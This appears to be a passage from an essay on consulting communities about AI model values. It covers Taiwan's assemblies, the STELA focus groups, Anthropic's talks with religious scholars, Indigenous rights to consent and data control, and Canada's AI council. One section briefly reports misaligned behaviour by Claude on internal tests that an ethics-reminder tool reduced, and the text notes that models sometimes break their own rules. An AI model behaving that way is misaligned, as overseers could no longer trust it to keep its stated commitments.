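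Tang sometimes speaks as if this were already happening, but does not name an Indigenous nation that has held such an assembly or give a rule that one has adopted. The local assemblies that Tang and the Ministry of Digital Affairs describe took place in Taipei and Tainan in 2023. Tang says the organisers spent a month asking people online how they felt about generative AI, then invited those who had made very good points to spend a day together. The ministry says it invited experts from industry, government and universities, along with individuals interested in AI. Neither method selects participants by lottery or makes them representatives of their city.

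According to Tang, the workshops produced a constitutional document for training TAIDE, Taiwan's own language model. Tang says the two cities had "very different expectations" about AI's role in the community, but does not say what they were. Tang has also said that the assemblies produced a different constitution in each city. If both sets of expectations went into a single model, someone had to reconcile them, and Tang does not explain who or how. The recommendations the Ministry of Digital Affairs published include regular public hearings and more workshops, which are advice to a government rather than instructions for a chatbot.

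An Indigenous nation or a language community could still use much the same method as Taiwan's national assembly. Participants could use the same software, hear experts in the same way and have one vote each. If the 20,000 speakers drew 160 people from among themselves, the tenth of the community that wants the chatbot to tell the stories in full would have about 16 members in the assembly. In a national assembly of the same size, that tenth would have about a 3 per cent chance of having even one. The participants would be deciding their own community's rule, so the rest of the country could not outvote them.

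The assembly's decision would bind a model that the community controlled, but it would bind the national chatbot only if the chatbot's developer had agreed to follow it.

The community might also object to the lottery. By custom, only certain elders tell some of the stories, but a random draw would give a 20-year-old the same chance as an elder of deciding what happens to those stories. Some speakers might welcome that, and others might consider it a breach of the custom that the assembly was supposed to protect. An outside organiser who chooses in advance to count every speaker equally has already sided with the first group.

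## Are communities represented when a developer invites their members?

A developer that wants to hear from a small community can invite some of its members rather than wait for a lottery to pick one. Google DeepMind did this with four groups of Americans in 2022 and 2023, and Anthropic has done it since 2025 with religious and philosophical thinkers. Both companies invited people because of the group or tradition they belonged to, but neither gave any group a vote.

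Someone who accepts such an invitation may act as an informant, an adviser or a delegate. An informant tells the developer about a tradition or a way of life, and her main duty is to be accurate. An adviser recommends what the developer should do and speaks only for herself. A delegate states the position of a group that has authorised her to speak for it.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example invites a woman from the community of 20,000. She is an informant when she explains the winter rule and an adviser when she says she thinks a short summary would do no harm. Only a delegate could say "we accept a summary" and commit the community to it. She might say all three things within five minutes, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to treat her advice as the community's consent.

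### Forty-four people in eight focus groups

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) studied which rules people from historically marginalised communities would want a chatbot to follow. Their team at Google DeepMind held eight online focus groups, two each for women, Latina/o/x, African American and Southeast Asian participants. They chose these communities partly for their history of marginalisation in the United States and partly because recruiting from them was feasible. An outside vendor recruited 44 fluent English speakers, nine to twelve from each community, and each participant received $150.

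The researchers first asked experts on hateful speech to list themes, such as the suggestion that Latino people are in the country illegally. They then had a language model play both a chatbot and a hostile user trying to provoke it, which produced hundreds of conversations on each theme. They picked six to ten for each session, leaving out the plainly harmless and the severely toxic ones because borderline cases would give participants more to discuss. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again.

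In one conversation, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a computer science PhD. The chatbot first says the user is probably eligible, but when it learns that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years, it replies that the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant worried that such an answer could discourage someone from pursuing higher education. Another wanted the chatbot to admit that it could not judge and to suggest somewhere that could.

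The African American groups read a reply that attributed the shortage of Black people in technology to unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called it "partly correct" but said it left out the worse services that state administrations give to Black schools. A vote on short statements would probably not have produced this correction, because the participant was responding to an omission in a particular answer.

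Two of the researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, when a participant said a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They kept a rule even if only one of them had drawn it from a session. After merging similar rules, they had 38. Outside experts checked these against the participants' words, but the participants did not check them. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, by contrast, participants wrote the statements but saw no examples of how a model might behave.

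### What the groups asked for

Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules with those that Anthropic had published for Claude, Google DeepMind for an earlier chatbot called Sparrow, and Meta for Llama 2. They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories. Six of the categories appear below, each as a share of all the labels that a set of rules received.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
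|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honesty about itself | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Respecting human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpfulness | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humility | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |

Humility here means acknowledging uncertainty and not making assumptions about the user. Participants also wanted sources for factual statements, and several insisted that politeness should never override truth.

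The method probably explains some of these differences. The researchers had removed the most toxic conversations, so participants had less reason to demand rules against serious harm. People are unlikely to propose a rule about weapons or privacy after reading about a scholarship, but they may well ask for impartiality after reading conversations about stereotypes. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that using pre-selected conversations left gaps in the rules.

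STELA suggests that people whose experiences others often dismiss may care especially about even-handed answers, though it calls this conjecture. The representative sample in Anthropic's 2023 experiment also emphasised objectivity and impartiality, without having read any conversations about stereotypes. That makes it more likely that STELA's participants wanted impartiality, but less likely that they wanted it because they belonged to marginalised groups. The study had no comparison group from outside these communities, so it cannot show whether they want something different from Americans in general.

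The four communities also differed from each other. The Southeast Asian sessions produced eight rules about helpfulness, while the women's sessions produced two. The women's sessions produced four rules about being considerate, while the Latina/o/x sessions produced none. But each count comes from two conversations among about five people, and another dozen participants might have reversed these differences.

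The rules that only one community raised are more useful. Latina/o/x participants did not want the chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens". African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour, and Southeast Asian participants did not want it to denigrate a group's customs. One person can tell a developer that a term is insulting, just as one speaker of the minority language could tell it about the winter rule. But the developer would need to ask far more people to find out how many Latino Americans object to the term, or how strongly.

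### From participants to communities

Bergman and colleagues do not claim that twelve people can speak for Southeast Asians in the United States. They describe the four groups as large and varied. "Southeast Asian" alone includes Filipino Catholics, Vietnamese Buddhists and Hmong families from Laos. They expect the exact views to change if someone repeats the study, but they think other researchers could confirm or complicate the broad themes, particularly those that several groups shared.

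They also admit that the process was not fully deliberative, since nobody asked participants to reach agreement. It was not fully participatory either, since participants did not propose rules or control the study's materials. They leave open how many groups a developer would have to consult, and whether it should tune models to the values of each place. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* gives a reason to doubt that any number would be enough. It argues that every attempt at alignment relies on a narrow target, and that communities outside the target risk being portrayed in demeaning or one-dimensional ways, or not at all. On that view, consulting four more groups would help those groups, but everyone else would still face the same problem.

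No community authorised the participants. The moderator and the researchers saw them on video but knew them only by two letters each had chosen. This anonymity protected people discussing insults against their own group, but it also kept their communities from finding out who had spoken about them or replacing those speakers. The participants acted as informants, and as advisers when they suggested better replies.

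The researchers set nearly all the questions. In each community's first session, however, the moderator asked what the conversations had missed, and the team used the answers to prepare the second session. A speaker of the minority language could have brought up the winter stories then. The stories would probably never have come up otherwise, because the study was about toxic speech.

Google DeepMind had no duty to use the rules. Bergman and colleagues did not test them on a model, and write that it is not yet known whether such rules reduce harm better than a developer's own. A second set of reviewers checked the rules against safety practice, law and human rights, and found some tensions. The researchers left the rules unchanged, but they argue that deferring to experts may sometimes be a necessary correction, because people's preferences are not always ethical. A developer could therefore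 have good reasons to overrule a community, but this design would also let it do so without giving reasons.

### Anthropic's talks with religious thinkers

Anthropic's consultations have been less systematic and much closer to the people who train the model. *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times report by Elizabeth Dias reprinted in the Salt Lake Tribune, draws on interviews with 20 of the thinkers involved. Dias reports that Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads research into how Claude works internally, began contacting religious thinkers in autumn 2025.

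In late March 2026 the company hosted about 15 Christians for two days at its headquarters. They came from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business. Four of them described the meeting to The Washington Post for its article *Can a chatbot have a soul?*. The group had discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of self-harm, what attitude it should take to being shut down, and whether it could be a "child of God". Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University, said the meeting was the first in a planned series with different traditions.

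Anthropic announced in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that by May it had talked with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Fauria (2026) points out in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* that Anthropic did not list the groups. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the announcement which traditions Anthropic has not yet heard from.

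Anthropic mainly wanted advice on what it calls moral formation, meaning how good character develops and holds up under pressure. The company said it wanted Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal rigour, rather than align with any one tradition's worldview. It hoped the talks "might inform" Claude's constitution, as well as the values it trains Claude to have and the behaviours it tests.

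Someone can advise on moral formation without being asked how a chatbot should treat her own tradition. Suppose Anthropic invited an elder from the community in the example. She might talk for two days about how her people raise honest children without anyone mentioning the winter stories, though she could bring them up herself. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who attended one of the Christian meetings, told Fauria that company staff first explained their models and then the guests responded. She said the questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should learn to read with a chatbot.

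The staff seem to have been candid about needing help. One participant, writing for AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies, recalls hearing "We can't answer these big questions ourselves." The writer adds that calling this a request for theologians to guide Claude's training would go too far. Green similarly said in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that the company's power was outstripping its "in-house wisdom".

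Some of the Christians had wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies, since it was in dispute with the Trump administration at the time. All four who spoke to the Post came to believe that it sincerely wanted outside views. Their judgement is good evidence about the staff's motives, but Anthropic still chose the guests and could ignore their recommendations.

### Nondisclosure agreements and reporting back

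Dias found that Anthropic had required many participants to sign nondisclosure agreements covering its unpublished research, and had insisted on keeping key aspects of many conversations confidential. Technology companies often ask this of visitors. Advisers such as lawyers and consultants can work under these agreements because they owe their clients only their own judgement.

Working under the agreements would be much harder for a delegate. If a synagogue sent a member to negotiate over how Claude discusses Jewish law, its other members would need to know what Anthropic had proposed before they could instruct her, and what she had accepted before they could object. Some participants did talk despite the agreements, four to the Post and 20 to Dias, but a congregation that learns about a meeting from a newspaper months later cannot correct what its member said there.

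The company also influenced its guests. According to Dias, the talks were held to learn how to apply religious moral thought to AI models and to raise the possibility that the models are conscious. Many participants arrived sceptical of that possibility and left ready to take it seriously, and at least a few were persuaded. They may have been right to change their minds, but the unpublished research they heard about came from the company that wanted their advice, and people outside the meetings could not examine it. In Taiwan's 2024 assembly, by comparison, experts reviewed the briefing booklet.

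The guests also had very different standing in their traditions. One, according to The Salt Lake Tribune, was an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose apostles belong to one of its governing councils. Another was Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox scholar and former computer engineer who wrote a dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness. The apostle has far more authority to speak for fellow believers than Navon does. But even an apostle can attend as a private adviser, and is a delegate only if the church has sent him to state its position.

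### One experiment that came out of the talks

Anthropic's announcement describes one result of a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. The discussion kept returning to how much people rely on others to help them behave well. A mentor, for example, can serve as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to act against her own values. Anthropic's staff wondered whether something similar would help a model, so they gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments.

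Claude tended to use the tool just before it did something consequential, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into the way Claude makes decisions, misaligned behaviour fell a lot on several of the company's internal tests. They didn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

This is a real and promising effect of the talks on Anthropic's research. But the tool reminded Claude of commitments it already had, which Anthropic had written. It might make Claude better at following its constitution, including any provision that a community dislikes, though it gives no community influence over the provisions. Anthropic presented the tool as an experiment and did not report changing the constitution as a result of the talks.

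### Faith organisations at a roundtable

In spring 2026, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies met religious leaders in New York for the first roundtable of the Faith-AI Covenant. This time the developers were guests of the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva-based group that also works against extremism and human trafficking. The Alliance organised the roundtable with Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later entered British politics and now runs the company Precognition, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable*.

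The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* reports that the Latter-day Saints, the Sikh Coalition, the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America, the Baha'i International Community and the Hindu Temple Society of North America sent representatives. These organisations have officers and ways of making decisions, so they can authorise someone to speak for them. But they can only give authority they have, so a temple society in North America could send a delegate for its own members but not for the world's more than a billion Hindus. Shields argues that faith leaders should have a voice partly because the world's religions have billions of followers. That is a good reason to listen to the leaders, but it does not show that their followers have asked them to decide how a chatbot should behave.

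The participating companies have so far promised only to talk, but Shields hopes the roundtables will eventually lead to a "set of norms or principles" that companies will abide by. If companies signed such a text, the religious organisations would have more influence than Anthropic's guests or STELA's participants had.

Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part, identified a difficulty with a shared text: "Religious communities see priorities differently." Two communities might agree that a chatbot should be truthful and should comfort the dying. If a dying man asked it whether he would see his wife again, one community might put comfort first and the other might want the chatbot to say it does not know. A covenant that listed both principles without ranking them would leave the developer to decide which came first, as the unranked public constitution did in 2023.

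Religious bodies can also state a position without an invitation. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution calling on its members to "proactively engage and shape" new technologies such as AI. Local churches send the people who vote on the convention's resolutions, which gives the text a kind of authorisation that an invitation from Anthropic did not give its hand-picked guests. But the resolution is much too general for a developer to use in deciding how to answer a question about baptism, and developers have no obligation to read it.

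The three consultations have much in common.

| | STELA | Anthropic's talks | Faith-AI Covenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the participants | A vendor, using the researchers' criteria | Anthropic | The organisers, through faith organisations |
| Who authorised them | No one | No one, so far as the company has reported | At most, their own organisations |
| Who set the questions | The researchers; participants could add themes | Mainly Anthropic; guests could raise others | The organisers |
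| What the developer had to do with the answers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing yet; the organisers want principles that companies will follow |

### When the categories are fixed beforehand

Critics object that developers make the most important decisions before they invite anyone. In an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained that such talks cover only how to make these systems good, on the assumption that companies will build them. Baker thinks the public should first be able to question whether to build them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called the outreach to religion a distraction at best.

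Other critics question the categories developers use. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told Fauria that people conventionally think of religion as a rule book, an idea that fits faiths centred on scripture much better than others. A developer that asks every tradition for its moral principles will get clear answers from some and distorted ones from traditions that consist largely of ritual and relationships. For example, a developer might record the winter rule as "respect sacred stories", although the rule is about who tells a story, to whom and at what time of year.

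Even a count of "more than 15" groups depends on where someone draws the boundaries. The religious studies scholar Tomoko Masuzawa points out that before European scholars arrived, the people who practised what are now called Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions. STELA's "Southeast Asian" category has the same weakness. People may accept an invitation under a label without thinking it describes a group with views of its own.

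Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, makes this criticism more precise by distinguishing outcome pluralism from procedural pluralism. A system has outcome pluralism if it can give diverse answers or reflect a range of preferences. A process has procedural pluralism if the people affected have authority over how it frames the problem, which categories and evidence it uses, how it combines their answers and when it revises the result. Claude could show outcome pluralism by describing a holiday from the viewpoints of five religions, even if none of the five had any authority over the description.

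Mushkani draws on earlier research on participation, which holds that consultation becomes token when it comes after the core decisions. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* distinguishes several degrees of power. Consultation lets people speak, co-design lets them influence the categories, and delegated authority gives them a defined right to decide something. A veto or a right to pause lets them stop a release under agreed conditions, and a right of appeal lets them make a named person respond to an objection. By this standard, Anthropic's talks were consultation. STELA came slightly closer to co-design, because participants in the first sessions influenced the conversations discussed in the second.

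One of Mushkani's examples shows that early involvement is not enough either. A two-year project worked with 30 community organisations on an AI model that generates images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts and reduced them to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. People then compared pairs of images, and the developers trained the model on whichever image the majority preferred. In tests, people favoured the retrained model's images more often than the original model's.

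However, participants often judged two images to be equal. They may have found the choice ambiguous, seen a trade-off between two criteria or disagreed among themselves. The model was trained on pairs of a preferred image and a rejected one, and this method had no good way to use such answers. Although the communities had chosen the criteria, training still removed much of what they said about them. Mushkani offers the case as an illustration of how this can happen, not as a test, and does not conclude that such methods fail. The argument for giving communities more authority rests mainly on what developers owe to the people they affect, since nobody has yet shown that doing so produces better models.

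### Is it more honest to listen without claiming a mandate?

A developer could answer that these criticisms set too high a standard for a conversation. Only a community can make someone its delegate, so a developer can't do it by inviting her. If Anthropic had given each of its 15 Christian guests a vote on Claude's constitution, it would have given power to people whom no church had elected for the purpose, out of more than two billion Christians worldwide. That would have made the process less representative, even though it would have looked more so. A company doesn't mislead anyone if it only asks knowledgeable people what they think and admits that it will make the decision itself.

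This is a good answer to the charge of deception. Bergman and colleagues state what their focus groups cannot show, and Anthropic promised only that its talks "might inform" its work. The answer would fail if a company later cited the talks as proof that religious communities had approved its rules. A phrase such as "we consulted more than 15 groups" makes that mistake easy, because it describes talks with people from those groups as talks with the groups themselves.

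It is a weaker answer to Baker and Mushkani, whose complaint is about power. Even if a developer truthfully tells its guests that nothing they say will bind it, it will still have made the main decisions before they arrive. A lack of delegates also doesn't excuse a developer from looking for some. Anthropic could ask a church or a council to choose its own representative, and accept that choice.

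Short of that, a developer could promise to respond to the advice it receives. OpenAI did something like this after its 2025 survey by publishing which of the participants' preferences it had not adopted and why. In its announcement, Anthropic describes an idea it tried, but not the advice it turned down. It could list the recommendations it received and its response to each, leaving out the unpublished research that the nondisclosure agreements protect. Participants could then check whether Anthropic had understood them, and other members of their traditions could object to the advice itself.

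More consultation also burdens the people consulted. Mushkani warns of unpaid work and fatigue, and recommends payment, translation and a limited scope. A community of 20,000 may have only a few elders who know the winter stories well. If ten developers each invited them to a two-day meeting, the elders would spend 20 days explaining the same rule, with no assurance that any developer would follow it.

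The developer could act on some of what it heard without finding a delegate. If one speaker credibly explained that the community restricts its stories, the developer could reasonably stop the chatbot from retelling them while it enquired further, because it could lift the restriction later but could not take back a story the chatbot had already told. But if she said that she personally didn't mind the retelling, the developer would have learned one member's opinion and would still need to find someone who could give permission for the community.

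## What do Indigenous peoples claim beyond a place in the sample?

About 18 per cent of New Zealanders are Māori, so a representative sample of 1,000 New Zealanders would include about 180 of them. A developer could report their answers separately with a margin of error of around 7 percentage points, and would not miss them altogether, as it might miss the 20,000 speakers in the earlier example. But Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, thinks Māori data should stay in Māori hands instead of going to technology companies, as Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*. A poll could measure how many Māori agree with her, but the developer would still make the decision.

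### Peoples with governments of their own

Indigenous organisations often describe their members as "rights-holders" to distinguish them from stakeholders, who have only an interest in a decision rather than a claim. The Assembly of First Nations (AFN) is a national body for more than 600 First Nations in Canada. Its National Chief, Cindy Woodhouse Nepinak, used the word in August 2025 and called on governments to treat First Nations as full and equal partners in deciding how people design, govern and use AI tools.

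The claim rests on history and on existing institutions. In a resolution for its February meeting, which was not about AI, the Union of B.C. Indian Chiefs (2026) described First Nations in British Columbia as "sovereign Indigenous Nations and peoples". Their laws and governments predate the British Crown's assertion of authority over them and, on the chiefs' account, continue regardless of it. Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, the national Inuit organisation, speaks in similar terms. *Inuit could pursue foreign partners if relationship with Ottawa sours* (Murray, 2026) reports that the organisation called in June for Ottawa to coordinate better with "Inuit rights holders in decision-making" on Arctic policy. Inuit talk of finding foreign partners if relations with Ottawa go badly, which an ordinary interest group does not usually do.

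Indigenous peoples object to being treated as one minority among many because they claim a right to govern themselves. A minority that asks for more weight in a vote accepts that everyone will decide the question together, which Indigenous peoples dispute for certain questions. Nobody would settle Norway's school curriculum by polling Europe and giving Norwegian answers more weight, because the decision belongs to Norway. Indigenous peoples argue similarly about their languages, their knowledge and the services their members depend on. In *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park (2026) apply this argument to AI. They want Indigenous peoples to have meaningful authority over how developers build and use systems that draw on Indigenous data, languages or knowledge.

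### The UN Declaration and consent

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four later endorsed it. Most of the rights it sets out belong to peoples, and its first article recognises that Indigenous people hold human rights both collectively and as individuals.

| Article | What it provides | A possible case in AI |
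|---|---|---|
| 3 | A people may determine its political status and pursue its own economic, social and cultural development | A people decides whether its schools use a chatbot |
| 18 | A people may take part in decisions that would affect its rights, through representatives it chooses by its own procedures | A council, not the organiser, picks the person who joins a panel |
| 19 | A state must consult a people in good faith to obtain its free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect it | A ministry seeks consent before it uses AI to assess claims for benefits |
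| 31 | A people may maintain, control, protect and develop its cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and oral traditions | A community decides who may use its winter stories |

If Article 18 applied to companies, it would rule out the way Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose the people they consulted, because that choice would belong to the people whose rights are at stake.

Consent is free if a people gives it without pressure or manipulation. It is prior if the state asks before committing itself to a project, and early enough for the people to decide in its usual way. To give informed consent, the people must know what the project is, how long it will last, whether it can be reversed and what harm it may do. UN guidance treats consent as a collective decision that a people makes through its own institutions and may make conditional.

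Governments and Indigenous leaders disagree about what happens when a people refuses consent. Article 10 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples forbids a state to relocate a people without its consent. Article 19 is looser. It requires a state to consult "in order to obtain" consent, and governments have generally argued that this stops short of a veto. Many Indigenous leaders answer that a state is not seeking consent if it will go ahead regardless.

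The 20,000 speakers have already lost part of their chance to give prior consent, because the stories are in print and developers have probably trained models on them. Removing a text from a trained model is difficult, so the community could not simply withdraw the stories. But a developer could still ask for consent before using them in the next round of training and before settling the rule on retelling them. The community's council might accept short summaries for two years and then want to review the chatbot's answers again. For that consent to be informed, the developer would have to tell the council that a model sometimes breaks its own rules, and how often.

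### Who has to comply

The Declaration sets out duties for states, but it is not a treaty and does not bind even states as a treaty would. It can gain legal force when a state passes a law to implement it. In 2021 Canada passed an act that requires the government to make federal law consistent with the Declaration, and in 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada treated the act as having brought the Declaration into domestic law. New Zealand has no such act, and the coalition that took office in 2023 said the Declaration had no binding legal effect on the country.

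Neither arrangement puts a direct duty on an AI company. Canadian courts have also developed a duty to consult Indigenous peoples before decisions that may harm their rights, but the Supreme Court held in 2004 that only the Crown, not private companies, owes this duty. The UN's guiding principles on business expect companies to respect human rights, but no court enforces them. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore write a rule about an Indigenous people's stories without consulting that people and break no duty under the Declaration.

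A model that a government made or bought would be different. If Denmark adopted the "living constitution" that Beltoft and colleagues propose, and public bodies used the model to serve people in Greenland, the constitution would look much more like the administrative measures that Article 19 covers. The same would be true of a law that set rules for how companies' chatbots must behave.

First Nations leaders have asked for laws of this kind. In the Assembly of First Nations' *On Time Draft Resolutions Package AGA 2026* (2026), a draft resolution moved by Chief Izaiah Swampy of Samson Cree Nation would direct the AFN to press Canada for "strict, binding regulatory frameworks" developed with First Nations and covering all AI developers and cloud providers. The draft is good evidence of what its sponsors want, but not of what the assembly decided, since chiefs passed only 38 of the meeting's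 58 resolutions (AFN, *AFN Annual General Assembly*, 2026).

### Data, knowledge and a model's values

Most Indigenous statements about AI concern data. In December 2025, chiefs adopted the Assembly of First Nations' *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* by consensus. They affirmed that First Nations will control which of their data they share and who may see the products made from it. They also wanted compensation when others use First Nations knowledge, and complained that outsiders had used data without permission to make products that misrepresent First Nations languages and cultures.

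The resolution relies on OCAP, a First Nations standard that stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under it, a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, controls how researchers collect and use it, can access it wherever it is held, and preferably keeps it in its physical possession. The chiefs have dealt with data governance for longer than they have dealt with AI. The Assembly of First Nations' *First Nations Data Governance Strategy* (2025) cites a 2016 resolution that recognised data sovereignty as the cornerstone of rebuilding their nations.

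In 2019, a network of Indigenous researchers published an international counterpart, the CARE principles. The principles were a response to a movement for open scientific data that focused on making data easy to find and reuse.

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of data about them.
- Authority to control: they should govern such data, including how it represents them, their lands and their knowledge.
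- Responsibility: people who work with the data should show how their work supports self-determination.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern at every stage, including later uses.

The principles have no legal force unless a law or contract adopts them. They also barely cover most of what a model's constitution contains. A people might have strong views on how a chatbot should balance honesty against kindness, but a right to control data does not entitle it to decide that for everyone.

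Some rules about knowledge, however, are also rules about a model's behaviour. "Do not retell these stories in full" governs what the model says, and the community's authority over its oral traditions is a reason to adopt it. The CARE principle on authority also covers how data represents a people. In the Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence*, Traci Morris, who directs the Tribal Nations Policy Institute, uses "Tribal digital sovereignty" for the way Indigenous nations govern their models, code, contracts and data centres as well as their data. A nation that governs its own models can also decide their values.

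It is harder to justify giving a people control over everything other people's models generate about it. New Zealand's government has no right to approve ChatGPT's answers about New Zealand, and a chatbot that needed such approval would be useless to the government's critics. Members of an Indigenous community may also want to criticise their own government. Article 15 of the Declaration says that education and public information should appropriately reflect the dignity and diversity of Indigenous cultures, but under Article 16 states should only encourage privately owned media to reflect that diversity, without limiting free expression. The case for control is therefore much stronger for a restricted story, which the community holds and shares by its own rules, than for an account of the community's politics.

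### Four steps from consultation to control

An organiser who accepts that a people is more than a share of the sample can respond in several ways. Only two of the examples in this table come from work on AI.

| Step | What the people can do | What happens if it objects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give its views | The government or developer still decides | Canada's consultation on its AI strategy in 2025 |
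| Reserved seat | Choose a member of the body that decides or advises | The other members can outvote its member | The seven Māori electorates in New Zealand's Parliament |
| Consent | Agree, refuse or set conditions | The decision cannot go ahead | The Tahltan Nation's 2022 agreement with British Columbia about a mine |
| Control | Run its own system by its own rules | It changes the system | Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recognition |

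Only Māori voters who choose to join a separate electoral roll can elect the members for the seven Māori electorates. But those seven members, in a parliament of about 120, need allies to stop a law. By contrast, British Columbia agreed that its environmental approval of a mine at Eskay Creek would depend on the consent of the Tahltan Central Government, so the province could not outvote the Tahltan. No leading AI developer appears to have given an Indigenous people the same power over a rule for its chatbot.

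Each step gives a people more power than the one before, but over different things. A people can have complete control over its own small model and still have no say in the chatbots that most of its members use. A consultation gives it less power, but can be about those chatbots.

### Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence

On 2 October 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, launched a council to advise on the country's AI strategy. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names 13 members, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They will advise on matters such as AI safety, protecting democracy and building computing infrastructure that Canada controls. Ministers and their departments remain responsible for policy, so the council cannot write rules for a model. It may, however, influence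 the rules the government writes for AI companies and its own services.

Carney said that prosperity and sovereignty belong to "nations that can build, adopt, and govern AI on their own terms", and a First Nation could make the same claim about itself in the same words.

Later that month a campaign called AI by All published an open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. It points out that the announcement identifies no dedicated representation for Indigenous peoples, workers, disabled people or the young. The letter proposes seats for most of these groups, but for Indigenous peoples it proposes a separate nation-to-nation process, which the government would design with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments and organisations. However, its headline demand lists Indigenous peoples with civil society and "equity-seeking communities", which shows how easily even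 sympathetic outsiders treat a people as one more interest group.

A campaign cannot speak for Indigenous governments, but First Nations had made similar complaints before the council existed. The Assembly of First Nations (AFN) told a parliamentary committee that Ottawa had not properly consulted First Nations on Bill C-27, an earlier bill on privacy and AI. In their December 2025 resolution, the AFN's chiefs objected that it had no representation on the task force helping to write the AI strategy. They also called on Canada to obtain the free, prior and informed consent of any First Nation that government use of AI may affect, particularly where AI helps to deliver benefits and essential services, such as those under Jordan's Principle, which holds that First Nations children should receive the services they need without delay. This demand concerns not only data but also how an AI system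 should treat the people who depend on it.

The government's record mostly concerns consultation. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released in June 2026, mentions more than 11,000 submissions and says the government heard from First Nations, Métis and Inuit leaders. This does not contradict the chiefs' complaint, because a minister can listen to leaders and still keep control of every decision.

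Suppose the government added three seats, one each for First Nations, Inuit and Métis. Indigenous people, who are about 5 per cent of Canada's population, would then hold nearly 19 per cent of the seats, but the other 13 members could still outvote them. The Inuit would gain the most relative to their population. They number about 70,000, or 0.2 per cent of Canada's population, the same share as the minority-language speakers in the earlier example.

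The First Nations seat would be the hardest to fill, because one person would have to represent more than 600 governments. Many chiefs do not want even the AFN to negotiate for them. As iNFOnews reports in *Chiefs vote down major projects resolutions, say AFN shouldn’t negotiate for them*, a resolution on Ottawa's plans to speed up large projects fell short of the 60 per cent support it needed at an assembly in Winnipeg. A draft on large projects for the July 2026 assembly also states that advisory bodies appointed by the government "cannot determine positions on behalf of First Nations".

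That principle gives the government a reasonable defence. If an appointed council can't speak for First Nations, an Indigenous seat on it would not have made the relationship nation-to-nation, and ministers might have used the seat as proof that they had consulted. The government can also choose members of an expert council for what they know. But the defence works only if the government negotiates with Indigenous peoples somewhere else before the council's advice becomes policy. In July the AFN announced a meeting between First Nations and Canada's first ministers for 26 October, which is closer to the right kind of forum. The chiefs had also told the AFN to prepare its own national strategy on AI and First Nations data by December 2026, which governments could use as a basis for talks.

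First Nations, Inuit and Métis would probably want different arrangements. OCAP belongs to First Nations, while the Manitoba Métis Federation uses a version that replaces possession with stewardship. Inuit developers think communities must own technology for the Inuktitut language to protect it from malicious uses of AI, Baker (2026) reports in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*. In November the government named the members of a second council, on AI and culture, which Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026) describes as helping the government and the creative sector. Disputes about stories and languages might well come up there, but the ministers' appointees would be advisers unless a people had also authorised them to speak on its behalf.

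### How Te Hiku Media built its own speech recognition

Te Hiku Media is a radio station and media organisation that belongs to five Māori iwi, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. Over about three decades it had recorded many hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, including the speech of elders who had grown up with it. Staff wanted to transcribe the archive so that learners could search it, but transcribing by hand would have taken years, and commercial speech recognition did not handle the language well.

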